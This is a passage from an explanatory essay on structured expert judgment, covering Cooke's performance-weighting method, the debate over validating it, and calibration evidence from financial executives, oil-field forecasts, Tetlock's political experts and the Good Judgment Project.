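An expert's information score is zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the interval, and rises as she concentrates it. Her weight is proportional to her accuracy score multiplied by her average information score, or zero if her accuracy score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

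### Two experts and ten old products

Suppose the pump firm tests its marketing manager and a consultant on the first-year sales of ten products that other firms launched. One product sold 13,000 units. The consultant's fractiles were 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000, and the manager's were 5,000, 6,000 and 8,000, so sales exceeded both experts' highest fractiles. The interval runs from 2,000 to 14,000. The manager put 45% of her probability between 5,000 and 6,000, which is a twelfth of the interval, and this adds 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.083), or 0.76, to her information score. The four parts of her score add up to 1.01, and the consultant's add up to 0.28. Suppose these are also their averages over all ten questions.

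| | Consultant | Marketing manager |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 0.05 fractile | 0 | 2 |
| Between the 0.05 fractile and the median | 5 | 3 |
| Between the median and the 0.95 fractile | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 0.95 fractile | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from the expected shares | 1.50 | 10.62 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.19 | 0.014 |
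| Weight without a cut-off | 93% | 7% |

Suppose the consultant's curve for the new pump gives strong demand a probability of 0.55, and the manager's gives it 0.75. The equal-weight average is 0.65, above the owners' threshold of 0.615, so they would launch. Cooke's weights give 0.56, so they would not launch. Any cut-off between 0.014 and 0.68 would exclude the manager, leaving the consultant's 0.55.

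Even if her accuracy score had stayed the same, the manager would have had to give ranges more than a million times narrower to match the consultant's weight, because the information score depends on the logarithm of the ranges' width. In real panels, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands.

### How many experts pass

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 panels held since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions on subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets, antimicrobial resistance and food prices after Brexit. Only 140 of the experts, about a quarter, had an accuracy score above 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 500 would have scored above 0.05.

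The test is also lenient, since most panels had only 10 to 15 test questions. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss 20% of the true values, evenly on both sides. With ten questions, those two misses would give an accuracy score of 0.83. The same miss rate over a hundred questions would give 0.03. So some of the 140 who passed were probably overconfident too. But the chi-square distribution is only a rough guide with so few questions, as Nane and Cooke acknowledge in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024). They think the test can still detect large differences between experts, which most panels have.

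Most panels included one or two experts who passed, so a client who could identify them could still use experts. Reputation apparently does not help identify them, since Cooke reported in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, that good forecasting did not correlate with citations or status.

A client might want something other than accuracy in Cooke's sense. Nane and Cooke imagine two forecasters who each give 100 days a 5% chance of rain, 100 days a 15% chance, and so on up to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster says. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in every group below 50% and on 99% of the days in every group above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34. Nane and Cooke take this as a reason not to judge experts by the Brier score, and Cooke's method would give the second forecaster almost no weight.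 A farmer might draw the opposite conclusion, because that forecaster almost always knows whether it will rain.

### Clemen's objection

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the test questions in 32 of 33 panels. But the same questions had been used to set Cooke's weights, which gave them an advantage in this comparison.

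In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen therefore tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He left out one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the one left out. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in only 9 of the 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to Cooke's would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

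Colson and Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights, and gave a coin example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8, another at 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If we leave out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of heads rises to 0.68, so the missing tail gets only 0.32. The same happens with every toss, because leaving out a result always shifts weight to the expert who gave it the lower probability.

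The example shows that the problem is real, although Clemen's test exaggerates it. With little data, performance weights favor experts who were lucky, so weights from nine tosses would also do worse than equal weights on a new toss of a fair coin. The performance weights would give the result a probability of 0.68 or 0.32, with a geometric mean of 0.47, whereas equal weights always give 0.5.

Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights with 80% of the test questions and check them on the other 20%. With ten questions there are 45 ways to make this split, and they averaged the results over all of them. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 panels. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49, a result that would occur about once in five million times if the methods were equally good. Cooke said in the interview that Clemen's critique, which had prompted this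 work, was perhaps the most productive response to his data.

The advantage of Cooke's weights comes from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But the weighted forecasts had about twice as much information, which roughly means their 90% ranges were half as wide. A client would usually accept the lower accuracy score in exchange for the narrower ranges. However, Cooke's weights win partly because his own score multiplies accuracy by information, and two test questions are too few to show much about overconfidence. Justin Eggstaff and his colleagues found some support for the weights using a different measure. In an older set of panels, the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of their predictions.

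The weights do not help every panel. In a panel on surgical procedures in San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights. The best predictor of success was the accuracy of the panel's best expert. Neither the number of experts nor whether they were interviewed alone or together made a clear difference.

### Which experts, and on which questions

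Weighting experts would be pointless if they differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they did by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts on a panel, and they repeated this a thousand times for each panel. An imaginary expert might then have one person's answer about a volcano's ash and another's about its lava. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such panels. The researchers estimated that luck could explain the differences in perhaps a fifth of the panels.

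Still, experts on the same panel tend to err in the same direction. Nane and Cooke worked out where the true values for 16 questions about ice sheets fell in the distributions given by 20 experts. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On some questions nearly all the experts were too high, and on others nearly all were too low.

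Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found a similar but weaker pattern across 40 panels. The pattern reversed for whether the 90% ranges contained the true value, which depended more on the person than on the question. So the test questions mainly identify people who know how wide to make their ranges, and are less useful for finding someone whose best guess will be right when colleagues' guesses are wrong. When most of a panel was badly calibrated, the experts whose ranges agreed most with the others' tended to be the least accurate.

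### Combining ranges instead of best guesses

Many clients want only a single figure, and the panels suggest that it is a mistake to get one by averaging the experts' best guesses. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few people had guessed far too high, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

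An analyst combines experts' distributions by averaging the probabilities they give to each range of values. Averaging the ends of the experts' own ranges can give a very different result. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value, whereas averaging the probabilities still gives weight to both original ranges. Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as that from the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as that from a distribution with Cooke's weights.

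Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that experts' errors have fat tails, with huge errors so common that the average error may never settle down as more people join a panel. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* also reports tails fatter than a bell curve's, though its suggested remedy is simply to take the midpoint between the average and the median of the guesses. Averaging seems to work better for economic forecasts. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that it helps, but that 5 to 10 representative forecasters provide most of the benefit.

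### Finance chiefs on the stock market

Cooke's experts each answered a few questions on their own subject. A much larger record comes from thousands of business executives who answered the same question. In 2013 the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey published more than 13,300 forecasts that finance executives had made over ten years, each predicting the American stock market's return over the next year. Each executive gave a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. These ranges should have contained 80% of the actual returns but contained only 36%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80%.

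Like the Morgan Guaranty bankers, the executives were all forecasting the same thing, so ten years of their forecasts can be checked against only about ten separate annual returns, and the crash of 2008 made nearly everyone's forecast wrong at once. But a table of past returns would have given them a roughly calibrated range.

Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market were also overconfident about their own firms' prospects, and their firms tended to invest and borrow more. Overconfidence may lead executives to invest and borrow more, but firms that favor such policies may also choose confident people.

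A 2020 follow-up led by Michael Boutros tracked individual executives through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. When the market's return fell outside an executive's range, he usually made his next range considerably wider, but not wide enough. The researchers' explanation is that people who are too sure of their beliefs learn too little from each surprise.

### Forecasts of oil production

Capen had tested people in the oil industry with a general-knowledge quiz, but for decades nobody published a large comparison of the industry's production forecasts with the results, because companies kept the forecasts private. In Norway, however, the petroleum regulator asks operators to report a mean and a range for each year's output when they decide to develop a field. In 2020 Reidar Bratvold and his colleagues compared these forecasts with actual production from 56 fields between 1995 and 2017, and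 found that the forecasts were too high and their ranges too narrow.

Teams of specialists made these forecasts for investments of billions of dollars, using geological data and computer models. The operators also had a reason to be optimistic, since they had already decided to go ahead. As with research projects, selection could explain part of the bias, because a company rarely develops a field that it has underestimated. Selection does less to explain why the ranges were too narrow.

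Duane McVay and Mohammed Dossary estimated what such errors cost. They simulated companies that choose projects by estimated value, and made the estimates too optimistic and too certain by varying amounts. With moderate errors of both kinds, the chosen projects were worth 30% to 35% less on average than the companies expected. This result depends on their assumptions about the projects, but it shows how these errors can disappoint a company year after year, even without bad luck.

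### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living gave tens of thousands of probabilities, usually for three outcomes such as more, less or about the same. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. IFP, an American think tank, describes the regional specialists' forecasts as not much better than random guessing. Experts did about as well outside their speciality as in it, and simple statistical rules were more accurate than the experts.

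Among Tetlock's experts, the "foxes", who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, were better calibrated than the "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big theory. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away anything that did not fit their theory.

Whether specialists forecast better than generalists depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage. These events are rare, so the evidence is limited.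 The researchers calculated that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### Training, teams and selection

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, tested what makes forecasts better. It competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, and it randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without training, and alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Tetlock later wrote that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

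Selecting forecasters for their past accuracy also worked. Each year the project put its superforecasters into separate teams, and about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year. The correlation between a person's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. We would therefore expect a forecaster two standard deviations above average in one year to be about 1.3 standard deviations above in the next, so luck explained some of his record but not most of it. The superforecasters' results overstate the benefit of selection alone, because they also had able and enthusiastic teammates.

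*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares prediction markets, where people trade bets on events, with polls of forecasters working in teams. Markets and polls did about equally well, but in both, small groups of the best forecasters beat larger groups of ordinary ones. Choosing good forecasters seems to matter more than how their answers are combined, if there is a track record to choose them by.

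Training has given less consistent results elsewhere. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave one group scores after every answer and told them after each block of questions whether they had been overconfident. Neither this nor a simpler form of training improved calibration. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their views were better calibrated from the start, much like Tetlock's foxes. The tournament's training may have worked better because it taught people how to approach a forecast as well as how confident to be.

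A firm can't easily copy the tournament, which began with thousands of volunteers and had hundreds of questions whose answers were soon known. Cooke thinks these requirements rule out the approach for most scientific and engineering problems. His own method needs only about ten test questions when experts give ranges, but far more when they give probabilities of single events. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) cites a rule of thumb that each probability level should have enough questions that at least four of the events are expected to happen and at least four are expected not to. With ten levels from 5% to 95%, that takes about 290 questions. The pump firm could reasonably test its marketing manager's sales ranges in an afternoon, but it couldn't test the chief engineer's probability of 0.8 that quickly.
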